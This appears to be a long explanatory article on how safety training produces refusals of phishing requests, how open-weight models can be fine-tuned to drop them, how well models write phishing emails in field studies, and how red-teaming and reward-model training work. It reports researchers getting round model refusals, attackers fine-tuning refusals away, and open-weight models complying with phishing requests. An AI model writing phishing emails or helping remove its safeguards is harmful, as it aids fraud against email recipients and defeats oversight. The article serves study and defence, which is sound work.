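# Why safety-trained AI models refuse to write phishing emails, and why open-weight models can be made to write them

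## How language models are trained, tested and released

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. The companies that build these models train most of them to decline requests for help with crimes such as phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal information, pay money or open something harmful. Different kinds of model respond differently to a request such as "write an email that tricks this employee into giving a password". A base model, which has learned only to continue text, may write the email, refuse or produce something irrelevant, depending heavily on how its reply begins. A safety-trained closed model, which people can use only through a service its developer controls, will usually decline and may offer advice on spotting such emails instead. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, will usually write the email once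 someone has altered it to remove its refusals.

Official definitions of phishing differ on the attacker's goal. The *phishing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects several definitions, all of which centre on getting information from the victim. MITRE ATT&CK's *Phishing* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, treats phishing as a way into the victim's computer systems, so it also covers attachments and links that run malicious code. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or organisation (MITRE ATT&CK adds a particular industry). The request above is for spear phishing, since it concerns one employee. Besides the text of the message, which a language model can write, the attacker needs a sender's address that looks right and often a fake website to collect the password, and the model doesn't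 supply these by writing the email.

### Weights and the base model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. The model's weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between units in one layer and units in the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these connections when the model makes mistakes. Nobody sets the weights by hand or can tell what a single weight is for by looking at it.

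A model's weights are stored in an ordinary computer file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that the company released for download. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters (the weights and a few related numbers) in a file of about 61 gibibytes, and it fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller has 20.9 billion in a file of about 13 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Everything such a model has learned, including when to refuse a request, is in that file. The file contains no separate list of forbidden topics for the program that runs the model to check.

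The first and most expensive stage of training produces the base model. The developer gathers a large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over the whole body of text, which contained trillions of tokens for the gpt-oss models. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours.

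This procedure doesn't distinguish between text a model should imitate and text it shouldn't. A model improves its score by predicting an office memo, a bank's fraud warning or a fraudulent email, and a model trained on enough of the web will have learned what a password notice looks like and how a manager writes to a subordinate. Developers can remove some material before training. OpenAI filtered harmful content from the gpt-oss training text, focusing mainly on hazardous biological knowledge. Filtering is probably less effective against phishing, because a good phishing email is mostly an ordinary business email with a false sender and a false purpose. This fits with Bengio and colleagues' report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

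Some base models refuse requests even though no one has yet taught them to. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) put 200 unsafe requests to a base model from the Olmo 3 family, whose developer has published the training data and recipe. They fixed the first few tokens of each reply. With one opening, 42.4% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.2% for another opening that looked almost the same. Different openings moved the model's internal states towards different kinds of training document, including text containing refusals. The experiment used one fairly small model, and Wang and colleagues caution that such effects vary from model to model. Still, it shows that the base model in the opening example is hard to predict because it can produce either the email or a refusal.

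### Instruction training, safety training and refusal

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, chosen for the behaviour they demonstrate. It adjusts the weights in small steps, as the earlier training did. In instruction training, each example pairs a request with a good reply. After enough examples, the model answers a question, whereas a base model might continue the text with more questions.

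*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the procedure used for Olmo 3, lists 2.1 million request-and-reply examples, followed by 150,000 pairs of replies, one accepted and one rejected. Most of this data is general conversation, mathematics, logic puzzles and exercises in following instructions exactly. One collection of safety examples makes up 10,957 of the 2.1 million, or about 0.5 per cent.

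Safety training is fine-tuning and reinforcement learning meant to make a model decline or limit harmful help. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more probable. Safety training need not be a separate stage. The "standard" instruction training in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) includes refusal examples among its other examples. Training a model to draft a polite reminder adjusts the same set of numbers as training it to refuse to draft a fraudulent one.

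A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, use "hard refusal" for the familiar short apology. They explain that OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT to comply fully if a request looked safe and to refuse outright if it did not. GPT-5's training instead penalises unsafe content in the reply and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so the model can also give a general answer that leaves out the operational detail. The model would still refuse to write a phishing email to steal an employee's password, because that request states a harmful purpose. It should answer a question about why people fall for fake password notices. Refusal counts are now harder to use as a measure of safety, because a model can withhold the harmful part of an answer without declining the request.

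Models described as safety-trained vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that one publicly released instruction-trained model complied with about 70% of plainly harmful test requests. Its developer has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders cannot easily tell why. Some open-weight models will help with phishing without being altered. *GuardPhish* (2026) tested a group of open-weight models, as released, on 800 phishing requests, 200 each for websites, emails, text messages and voice calls. The most compliant model gave a substantive reply to 98.5% of the email requests, and *GuardPhish* rated 89% of its email results as ready to use. The most resistant model had a success rate of 2.5% on the website requests, but it answered so few requests of any kind that *GuardPhish* attributes the figure more to general caution than to specific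 training against phishing.

### Testing before release

Developers look for such failures by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can measure and correct the behaviour. The testers may be employees, hired specialists or volunteers. Bengio and colleagues mention one public effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers train each new version to resist known attacks, and people then find new ones.

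Further training can change a model's test results, so *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* measures safety at three stages. It first checks whether the base model will complete the beginning of a harmful text. It tests the model again after instruction training, and again after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics problems, because people routinely do this kind of fine-tuning to adapt models to their own work.

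It makes sense for a developer to test how a model could be modified before releasing it for strangers to modify. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them, one in biology and chemistry and the other in cyberattacks. It concluded that neither copy reached what its internal rules class as "High" capability. The cyberattack tests were hacking challenges and a simulated network, so the result has little bearing on whether the model can write a convincing email.

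### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Users send text to the developer's computers and get text back, through a chat page or an interface for programmers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service, without giving them the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

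People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* requires developers to publish the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, and to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. All of it must come on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models fall short because their licences restrict use and Meta has not released the training code. The gpt-oss models have a permissive licence, but their model card describes the training data only in general terms. Olmo 3 comes much closer to meeting the definition. This extra openness is very important to researchers. Wang and colleagues, for example, could edit Olmo's training data,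 retrain the model and see what changed, which they could not have done with the weights alone. It matters much less to someone who wants to remove a model's refusals, because the weights are enough for that.

Developers have good reasons to release weights. A hospital or a law firm can run the model on its own machines and keep its records there. Researchers can examine the model's internals, and speakers of a language that the developer neglected can fine-tune the model for it. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody can close an open model, although a developer can open a closed one at any later date. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework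 jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

### Two levels of safeguard

People rarely use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat page, web access and content processing. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights, and refusal is the main example. Whoever hosts the model can add system-level safeguards around it, such as filters on requests and replies, monitoring of how customers use the service, and account bans.

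If a fraudster sends the password request to a closed model, the model will probably refuse. If a cleverer wording gets past the refusal, a filter may catch the finished email before the user sees it. If the filter misses it too, the host may notice that one account has asked for two hundred similar emails since the morning, and shut the account down. None of these measures is reliable alone. Filters use computing power and attackers can defeat some of them, and a single phishing email may look like any other office message. Hosts use several measures together so that an attacker has to get past each one.

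A download contains only the weights. In its gpt-oss model card, OpenAI tells companies that build on the model that they may have to add safeguards to match the system-level protections around the models OpenAI hosts. A company that offers an open-weight model to paying customers can add them and has some reason to, but a fraudster who runs the same model at home has none. The remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse, which is stored in the weights, and the fraudster can change those with further training. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away, and that it could not then revoke their access. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

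Two questions remain. The first is whether safety training removes a model's ability to write phishing emails or only makes the model less likely to use it. The second is how much protection disappears once people other than the developer control the weights, and how much that matters for phishing.

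## How well language models write phishing emails

Safety training would hardly matter if language models wrote bad phishing emails. Researchers have tested them since early 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but people who cite the results often confuse four measures. Text quality is how convincing an email looks to a reader, usually a researcher or a survey participant. Click rate is the share of recipients who follow the link in a test email. Cost per message covers computing fees and sometimes the sender's time. Refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. *GuardPhish*, for example, counted how often open-weight models complied and rated what they wrote, but nobody received the emails, so it has no click rate.

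### How convincing the text looks

In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) created an email for each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament. GPT-3.5 condensed each MP's Wikipedia page into a short biography, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the biographies to write emails. In the paper's printed examples, an invented constituent asks the MP to open an attached report. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and completed the main steps in only a few hours.

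Hazell judged the results by reading them. GPT-3, the oldest model in the comparison, wrote a short note that could have been sent to any MP. GPT-3.5 wrote fluently but vaguely. GPT-4 mentioned the MP's earlier career, family background and political priorities, though Hazell concedes that parts of the emails were exaggerated or contrived. An open-weight, 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA did about as well as GPT-3.5 on what Hazell calls a superficial examination. Its output was more erratic, with some emails fairly convincing, some poor and some irrelevant.

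Hazell sent none of these emails, and no recipients rated them, so the comparison between models rests on the judgment of one reader who knew which model had written each email. Anyone can see from the examples that GPT-4 wrote more personal emails than GPT-3, but the comparison doesn't measure how many MPs would have opened the attachment.

Other studies have surveyed larger numbers of people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) showed one group of participants model-written spear phishing emails and another group real ones from an industry archive, both mixed with harmless emails, and asked how suspicious the emails looked. It used ratings partly because testing the emails on the people they targeted would raise serious ethical concerns. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asks people how they judge a message and what they would do about it, and keeps those answers separate from clicks in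 the field. This separation is sensible because people asked to rate an email for suspicion are already looking for something wrong with it, while employees clearing their inboxes usually aren't.

### Click rates among volunteers

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) measured click rates by sending emails to 112 people, whom they recruited through flyers and mailing lists at a university and divided at random into four groups. Every email offered a Starbucks gift card. The control group got an existing scam email, the second group got one written by GPT-4, and the third got one that the researchers wrote by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for deceptive messages. The fourth group got an email that GPT-4 drafted and the researchers improved using the same rules.

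The scam email drew clicks from 19–28% of its group, GPT-4's email from 30–44%, the hand-written email from 69–79% and the combined version from 43–81%. The lower figure in each range appears to be the percentage of the whole group who clicked, and the higher one the percentage among only those who clicked or answered the follow-up message. Only 77 of the 112 people answered that message, and the others may not have been reading their email. The ranges aren't confidence intervals and don't account for chance. With about 28 people in a group, the gap between 19% and 30% is about three people, so the experiment doesn't establish that GPT-4 did better than an ordinary scam.

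The hand-written email did much better than GPT-4's, but the two differed in more than their writing. The researchers had added a logo to the hand-written email and named the university when addressing its students, while GPT-4's email didn't mention the university.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran their next experiment on 101 people in 2024. They described it in a preprint that year, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and again in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, which appeared in February 2026. This time a model searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an individual email from it. The profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

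The control email, real spam that the researchers had toned down until email providers accepted it, got a click rate of 12%. Emails by human experts and fully automated emails each got 54%, and automated emails that a person had checked and sometimes corrected got 56%.

It is worth working out how much one of these percentages can bear. The figure for the fully automated emails corresponds to 14 clicks from 26 people. The standard error of a proportion, a measure of how far it is likely to stray by chance, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the proportion and n the number of people:

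√(0.54 × 0.46 / 26) ≈ 0.098

A rough 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 19 percentage points, on either side of the estimate, so the true rate for people like these could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%. Wilson's formula, which the researchers used for their error bars, suits small groups better and gives 35% to 71%.

For the control group, with 3 clicks from 26 people, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 4% to 29%. This doesn't overlap with the interval for the automated emails, so the experiment is good evidence that they beat that piece of spam, but weak evidence that they equalled the experts' emails. The observed difference between Claude and the experts is almost nil, but its margin of error is about 28 points in either direction, so the result might well have been the same if Claude had been 20 points worse or better than the experts.

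The expert benchmark is also easier to match than it sounds. The researchers wrote one email about a research collaboration and sent it to everyone in the expert group, whereas Claude wrote a new email for each recipient. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting mistake turned the last few lines into one large link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. Heiding and colleagues point out that a difference this size could be due to chance. The same caution applies to most comparisons with groups of two dozen.

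The researchers also scored the text themselves and would have changed nothing in 71% of the 2024 emails, compared with 25% of those from 2023. All the 2023 percentages are multiples of 25, which would fit a sample of only four emails. The improvement is believable, but its size is very uncertain.

### Click rates among employees

Employers often send their staff fake phishing emails as training, and researchers can use these exercises to reach thousands of people. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a study run with the security team of a large public university. Lateral phishing emails come, or seem to come, from a colleague's hijacked account. The university sent its staff test emails every month, to about 6,300 people in January 2023 and about 9,000 by the autumn. In October 2023 the team sent two emails written by people,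 and in November it sent three written by GPT-4. The system recorded who clicked the link and who then entered data on the page behind it.

| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a supervisor, human-written | 4,539 | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| From a supervisor, GPT-4 | 6,070 | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| Internal notice, human-written | 4,317 | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| Internal notice, GPT-4 | 2,925 | 4.0% | 0.2% |
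| All human-written (October) | 8,856 | 26.6% | 7.3% |
| All GPT-4 (November) | 8,995 | 16.7% | 6.8% |

The supervisor emails expose a weakness of click rate as a measure. By clicks the human-written email won easily, but by data entered GPT-4's did. About 44% of the people who clicked on GPT-4's email went on to enter something, against 21% for the human-written one. A fraudster who wants a password gets nothing from a click alone. (One who wants to install malicious software may need little more than a click, which is one reason researchers keep counting them.)

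Bethany and colleagues conclude from similar totals that the two kinds of email had a comparable effect, but the emails differed in subject as well as author. The human-written supervisor email asked for photographs for a presentation, while GPT-4's asked for ideas for a holiday party. The human-written notice was an urgent request from human resources, while GPT-4's announced new food options on campus. Fewer people responded to the food notice, as might be expected given its less urgent subject. The emails also went out in different months, and by November the staff had just been through October's exercise.

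The earlier months show how much the subject can matter. People wrote all the emails from January to October, and the click rate for the same workforce ranged from 2.3% in August to 26.6% in October.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, reports a better-designed experiment. The team, led from TU Berlin, tested 7,741 employees of another German university, TU Braunschweig, over two weeks, and assigned most of the emails at random. The researchers found public information online about 4,010 of the employees. Most of these employees received a personalized email written by a chain of open-weight models run on the researchers' own hardware. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, fewer than the smaller of the two gpt-oss models. Another 100, chosen at random, received a personalized email from a senior researcher,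 who spent seven minutes on each person. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by a human and the other by GPT-4o.

The personalised model-written emails drew 330 clicks from 3,177 delivered, or 10.4%. (The paper's headline figure of 10.0% is based on emails sent.) The generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, and the human-written one and GPT-4o's performed almost equally. The researchers conclude that personalising emails with a language model almost triples the click rate.

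That somewhat overstates the gain from individual emails, because the two groups contained different kinds of people. Employees with no public profile could only get generic emails, and they clicked on those less than employees with a profile did. The researchers also sent generic emails to some people with profiles, who clicked on 32 of the 547 delivered, or 5.9%. Individual emails were clicked about 1.8 times as often. That gain of 4.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.2, is still well beyond chance. Part of it may again come from the subject, since the generic emails concerned a password and a staff survey, while the individual ones mostly offered things like conference invitations and collaborations.

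The senior researcher's emails reached 24.2%, more than twice the models' rate, whereas AI and human emails did equally well in the 101-person experiment. At least two differences could explain this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a much stronger model than any in the Braunschweig chain, and the Braunschweig researcher was a stronger human competitor, having looked up every recipient and written to each one separately. Nobody has yet compared a leading model with a person working that way on a large enough group.

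Unexpectedly, the models did worse when they had more public information about somebody. The click rate was 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for those in the middle and 6.3% for those with the longest. The generic emails give little support to the idea that people with long public profiles, such as professors, are simply warier, since they drew 10 clicks from 183 deliveries both among people with the shortest profiles and among those with the longest. For the people with the longest profiles, individual emails therefore did hardly better than generic ones. Czybik and colleagues think the models paraphrased long profiles so heavily that few specific details remained in the emails. If so, this is a limitation of small models that better ones may not share.

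### Why the click rates cannot be pooled

| Study | Recipients | What they expected | Model-written emails | Other emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues (2023) | 112 volunteers | Marketing emails | 30–44% | Scam 19–28%; hand-written 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues (2026) | 101 volunteers | Marketing emails | 54% | Spam 12%; experts 54% |
| Bethany and colleagues | About 9,000 employees | Regular phishing tests | 16.7% | Human-written, a month earlier, 26.6% |
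| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 employees | A phishing test within weeks | 10.4% | Generic 3.9%; individual hand-written 24.2% |

An average of the fourth column would not represent any of the groups, because they were tested under different conditions. The volunteers had signed up for a study, supplied details about themselves and agreed to receive emails. In 2023 they were also expecting a real gift card as payment when the fake one arrived, and anyone who didn't click got the same email again three days later. The Braunschweig staff had received a warning and training material a week before the first email. The Braunschweig researchers regard their 10% as a lower bound because, in an earlier field experiment, people clicked more often when nobody had warned them.

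Consent is part of the difference. The volunteers agreed to take part, although the researchers, with an ethics board's approval, hid the purpose from them until afterwards. The employees took part because their employers ran the exercises. At Braunschweig nobody could withdraw, because the elected staff council insisted on anonymous results, so the researchers could not identify a person's data to delete it. Compulsory participation is harder to justify, but it produces a more realistic sample because it includes people who would never answer a flyer.

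The comparison emails differ as well, so it doesn't help to pool ratios in place of rates. Claude's emails did almost five times as well as a piece of spam, and the Braunschweig emails did 1.8 times as well as a competent generic message. The first ratio may be higher only because the spam was worse. None of the figures allow for spam filters, either. The Braunschweig team had the university's filter let everything through, and the 2024 team only used emails that had already got past the filters. (When the Braunschweig filter did examine the emails, it flagged one of 3,949.)

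People tend to leave out the study conditions when they repeat figures like these. *SoK*, a survey of research on model-written phishing that Chen, Wu and colleagues revised in 2026, cites an industry report that gives click rates of up to 54% for "AI-enabled phishing operations" and roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues obtained the same two percentages from two groups of 26 volunteers. If the report's figures come from that study, the 54% represents 14 clicks by volunteers, not results from actual phishing operations.

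### What an email costs

The studies agree most closely on cost. Hazell paid less than a cent per email with GPT-3.5 and about two cents with GPT-4, and calculated that an early version of Claude could produce a thousand emails in under two hours for $10. Heiding and colleagues put their 2024 emails at about four cents each, and Czybik and colleagues put theirs at just under three, including web searches and renting a graphics processor. The later figures, unlike Hazell's, include the cost of researching the recipient.

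The saving in human time is larger and much harder to estimate, because it depends heavily on how thorough one assumes the fraudster to be. In 2023 Heiding and colleagues valued an attacker's time at $100 an hour. They estimated that writing emails to 112 people by hand took 590 minutes, or $8.78 a person, while using GPT-4 took five minutes of the attacker's time for the whole group, or about seven cents a person. In 2024 they timed themselves researching and writing to four people by hand, which took 34 minutes per person. The researcher in the Braunschweig experiment took seven minutes per person, under a strict time limit, and still got the best click rate in that experiment.

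The 2024 team also calculated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. The result depends on how many clicks lead to money, and the researchers found no credible estimate of that. They used figures from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, and assumed that each success is worth $136 and that building the system costs about $16,000. On those assumptions, an attacker would break even at about 2,800 recipients with the highest conversion rate and at about 46,000 with the lowest. Because that range is so wide, the fiftyfold figure is best taken as an illustration. A later section discusses whether cheaper emails have led to more crime.

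### Recognising phishing emails

Language models can also judge whether emails are suspicious. In 2023, Heiding and colleagues gave 20 emails to four chatbots. Claude, the best of them, recognised the bad intent of only one of the four emails written by GPT-4 when asked what each was for, but it caught all four when asked how suspicious they were.

The 2024 test used 381 emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the emails that the team had sent to its volunteers. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that Claude rarely flags harmless ones. A filter that wrongly flags one legitimate email in seven would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 18. Bethany and colleagues report that their university's mail system delivered about 30 million emails in 90 days. Wrongly flagging just 1% of those would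 affect about 300,000 harmless emails.

Bethany and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise emails written by a model. It scored 98.96 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But recognising these emails is of limited use against phishing, because honest people also use models to write email.

### Refusals in these studies

None of these studies measured a refusal rate by giving a model a fixed set of requests and counting how many it declined. They mention refusals mostly as an obstacle. Hazell notes that models such as GPT-4 refuse a direct request for a spear phishing email, but found that the refusals could be avoided. Heiding and colleagues also got around ChatGPT's refusals in 2023, even though OpenAI made the model stricter during their study. In 2024, most models refused an explicit request, but this again didn't stop the researchers, and no model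 refused to gather information about the recipients.

The click rates therefore measure how well a model can write phishing emails when someone makes it try, not how often it would refuse a fraudster who simply asked.

### What was known in 2023 and what is known now

Research published by the end of 2023 supported the claim that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write fluent emails about a particular person for a cent or two, and that an open-weight model could sometimes do about as well as GPT-3.5. It did not establish whether such emails fooled more people than ordinary scams. The only one of these studies to send any emails was the 112-person experiment, which was too small to answer that question and used a GPT-4 email that wasn't personalized.

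The Braunschweig experiment has largely established that emails personalised automatically by models get more clicks than generic ones, even from staff who have just had a warning, and that small open-weight models running on a single graphics processor are good enough to write them. How models compare with skilled people is much less settled. The human did much better in the larger experiment, and the experiment that found a tie was too small to rule out a big difference in either direction.

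All of this evidence is also old for this field. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the Braunschweig models came out in 2024 or early 2025, and far stronger models have since replaced them. The newer models are unlikely to write worse emails, so the published results probably understate what current models can do, but they don't show by how much.

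## How red-teaming and safety training produce refusals

When a model refuses to "write an email that tricks this employee into giving a password", it has usually been trained on similar requests. Before the model's release, a tester asks an earlier version for such an email and gets it. A person or a program grades the reply as harmful. The developer adds the graded reply to the training data, retrains the model and tests it on similar requests that were kept out of training. Developers repeat this cycle with thousands of requests at a time. If the graders misjudge what is harmful, the model learns to refuse the wrong requests.

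### Finding a harmful reply

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI knew that the model could help with phishing. In GPT-4's system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI reports that an expert red-teamer followed a typical phishing workflow and used the model to draft emails aimed at a company's employees. GPT-4 drafted realistic material when it had background knowledge about the target. OpenAI concluded that the model was useful for some parts of social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access), such as drafting phishing emails. One expert's results are enough reason to train a model to refuse a kind of request, though they don't measure how often the model complies.

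The training itself needs many more examples. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected them. The company recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where it paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. The workers tried to make a chatbot behave badly on topics they chose. After each message, the page showed two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies gave each message two chances to produce a failure, and each choice gave Anthropic a comparison to train on. At the end of a conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The project collected 38,961 attacks, about 35% of which the workers considered successful.

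The attacks are less varied than their number suggests. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of them, and some reused a template with a word or two changed each time, because Anthropic paid by the task. The most common topics in a sample were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating. Phishing fits best in the last category, where attackers succeeded relatively often. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that such attacks may be subtler than the others.

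The researchers chose not to define "harmful" because people disagree about what it covers. To measure this disagreement, they had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations again. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 at best without the attacker's own rating. So the training data included many judgments that another careful person would have made differently.

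Graders would probably agree more about an email meant to steal a password, because its purpose is explicit in the request. They would still have to decide what counts as a failure. For example, a model might write the email but add a warning, or refuse but then explain which kinds of message work best. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) treats defining failure as a separate stage of red-teaming, because testers often start without a definition of the harm.

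### Using a model as the tester

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human attackers with a language model. The team, working mainly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, targeted a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also generated the questions, and a smaller model that the team had trained to recognise offensive language checked the chatbot's answers. Out of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

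The team then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model, rewarding it when the chatbot's reply was offensive. The success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions in that version contained the word "invisible" because training had settled on one pattern that worked. A developer who corrected only that weakness would have removed most of the failures but learned little about any others. A setting that kept the question-writing model closer to its starting point produced more varied questions, about as diverse and effective as those in an earlier set written by paid human attackers.

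Perez and colleagues tested for offensive language, and their method works for phishing only as well as a program can recognise phishing. Harmful replies that the program misses never reach the training data, and unless someone removes the harmless replies it flags, the model learns to refuse ordinary requests.

Automated attackers have become much more persistent since 2022. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different outer safeguards, describes an attacker built from a language model without safety training. It can call the target model up to 400 times per task, and when the target blocks it, it can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The tasks involve hacking, so a program can check whether an attack achieved its goal, such as encrypting certain files. A phishing email can't be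 tested that way without sending it to someone, so a grader has to judge the text, and the studies of click rates showed how uncertain judgments of text quality are.

### Turning graded replies into training data

The simplest way to use a failure found by red-teaming is supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs the tester's request with the reply the model should have given, perhaps a short refusal and an offer to explain how staff can spot phishing emails. Training then raises the probability of each token in that reply. Someone has to write or select the reply, and the example doesn't show how bad the alternatives are.

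Comparisons supply some of that information. It is also easier to say which of two replies is worse than to write a good one. From many such choices a developer can train a reward model, a language model altered to produce a single number for each reply. A common formula connects the numbers to people's choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

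Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If a refusal scores 5 points more than the phishing email, the formula predicts that raters will prefer the refusal 99.3% of the time. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

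Ganguli and colleagues trained their reward models mainly on comparisons from 17,739 attacks on their largest chatbot. They needed separate comparisons about helpfulness, because a model can score perfectly on harmlessness by refusing everything.

They then used the reward model in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chatbot wrote 16 replies to each message, and the system showed only the two that scored as least harmful. This system-level safeguard requires extra computing for every message and leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged, so someone who downloaded the chatbot alone wouldn't get it. In reinforcement learning, the extra computing happens during training and changes the weights so that the chatbot produces high-scoring replies directly.

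Both methods reduced harmful replies but did not eliminate them. By the workers' own ratings, the chatbot was hardest to attack when it used rejection sampling, though Ganguli and colleagues thought this was often because it gave evasive replies. Their best-known finding is that models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The reward model's scores show this trend, but the workers' ratings show no clear trend with size. The scores are weaker evidence than the ratings because these models were trained to maximise them.

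The team also tried a simpler safeguard, placing 14 examples of good conversations before each chat. This had reduced toxic output in their earlier tests with fixed prompts, but it made no discernible difference against people who were trying to elicit harmful responses. The fixed prompts may have been an easier test.

Developers still use supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) calls them "traditional methods" and says the company combined them with newer techniques.

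### What reinforcement learning does to the probabilities

If training only maximised the reward, a model could end up like the question-writing model that kept using the word "invisible". It might give one stock reply to everything, or produce odd text that exploits a mistake in the reward model. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the one they started with.

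Take one request, and let y stand for any possible reply. The starting model gives y the probability p₀(y), the new model gives it p(y), and the reward model scores it r(y). The quantity to maximise is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p₀(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward, the average score of the new model's replies. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the new and old models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β sets how much weight the divergence gets relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

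This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[q(y)/p₀(y)] + β ln Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the quantity to maximise turns it into

β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / q(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The remaining sum is the divergence of p from q, which is never negative and is zero only when p and q are identical. The best new model is therefore q, which gives each reply a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β).

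Suppose the starting model writes the password email 90% of the time and refuses the other 10%. Refusal earns 5 more reward than compliance, and β is 0.5. If the reward for compliance is 0, its weight stays at 0.9. The weight of refusal becomes 0.1 × exp(5/0.5) = 0.1 × 22,026, or about 2,203. The model then complies with a probability of 0.9 / 2,203.5, about 0.04%, or one reply in 2,450.

It isn't zero, and no finite reward would make it zero, because the formula multiplies each old probability by a positive number. The advantage of keeping that last sliver is tiny, though. In this example a model that always refused would score 3.8487 on the quantity to maximise, and the optimum scores 3.8489. The result depends much more heavily on β and on the starting model:

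| Compliance at the start | β | Compliance at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 5.7% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.04% |
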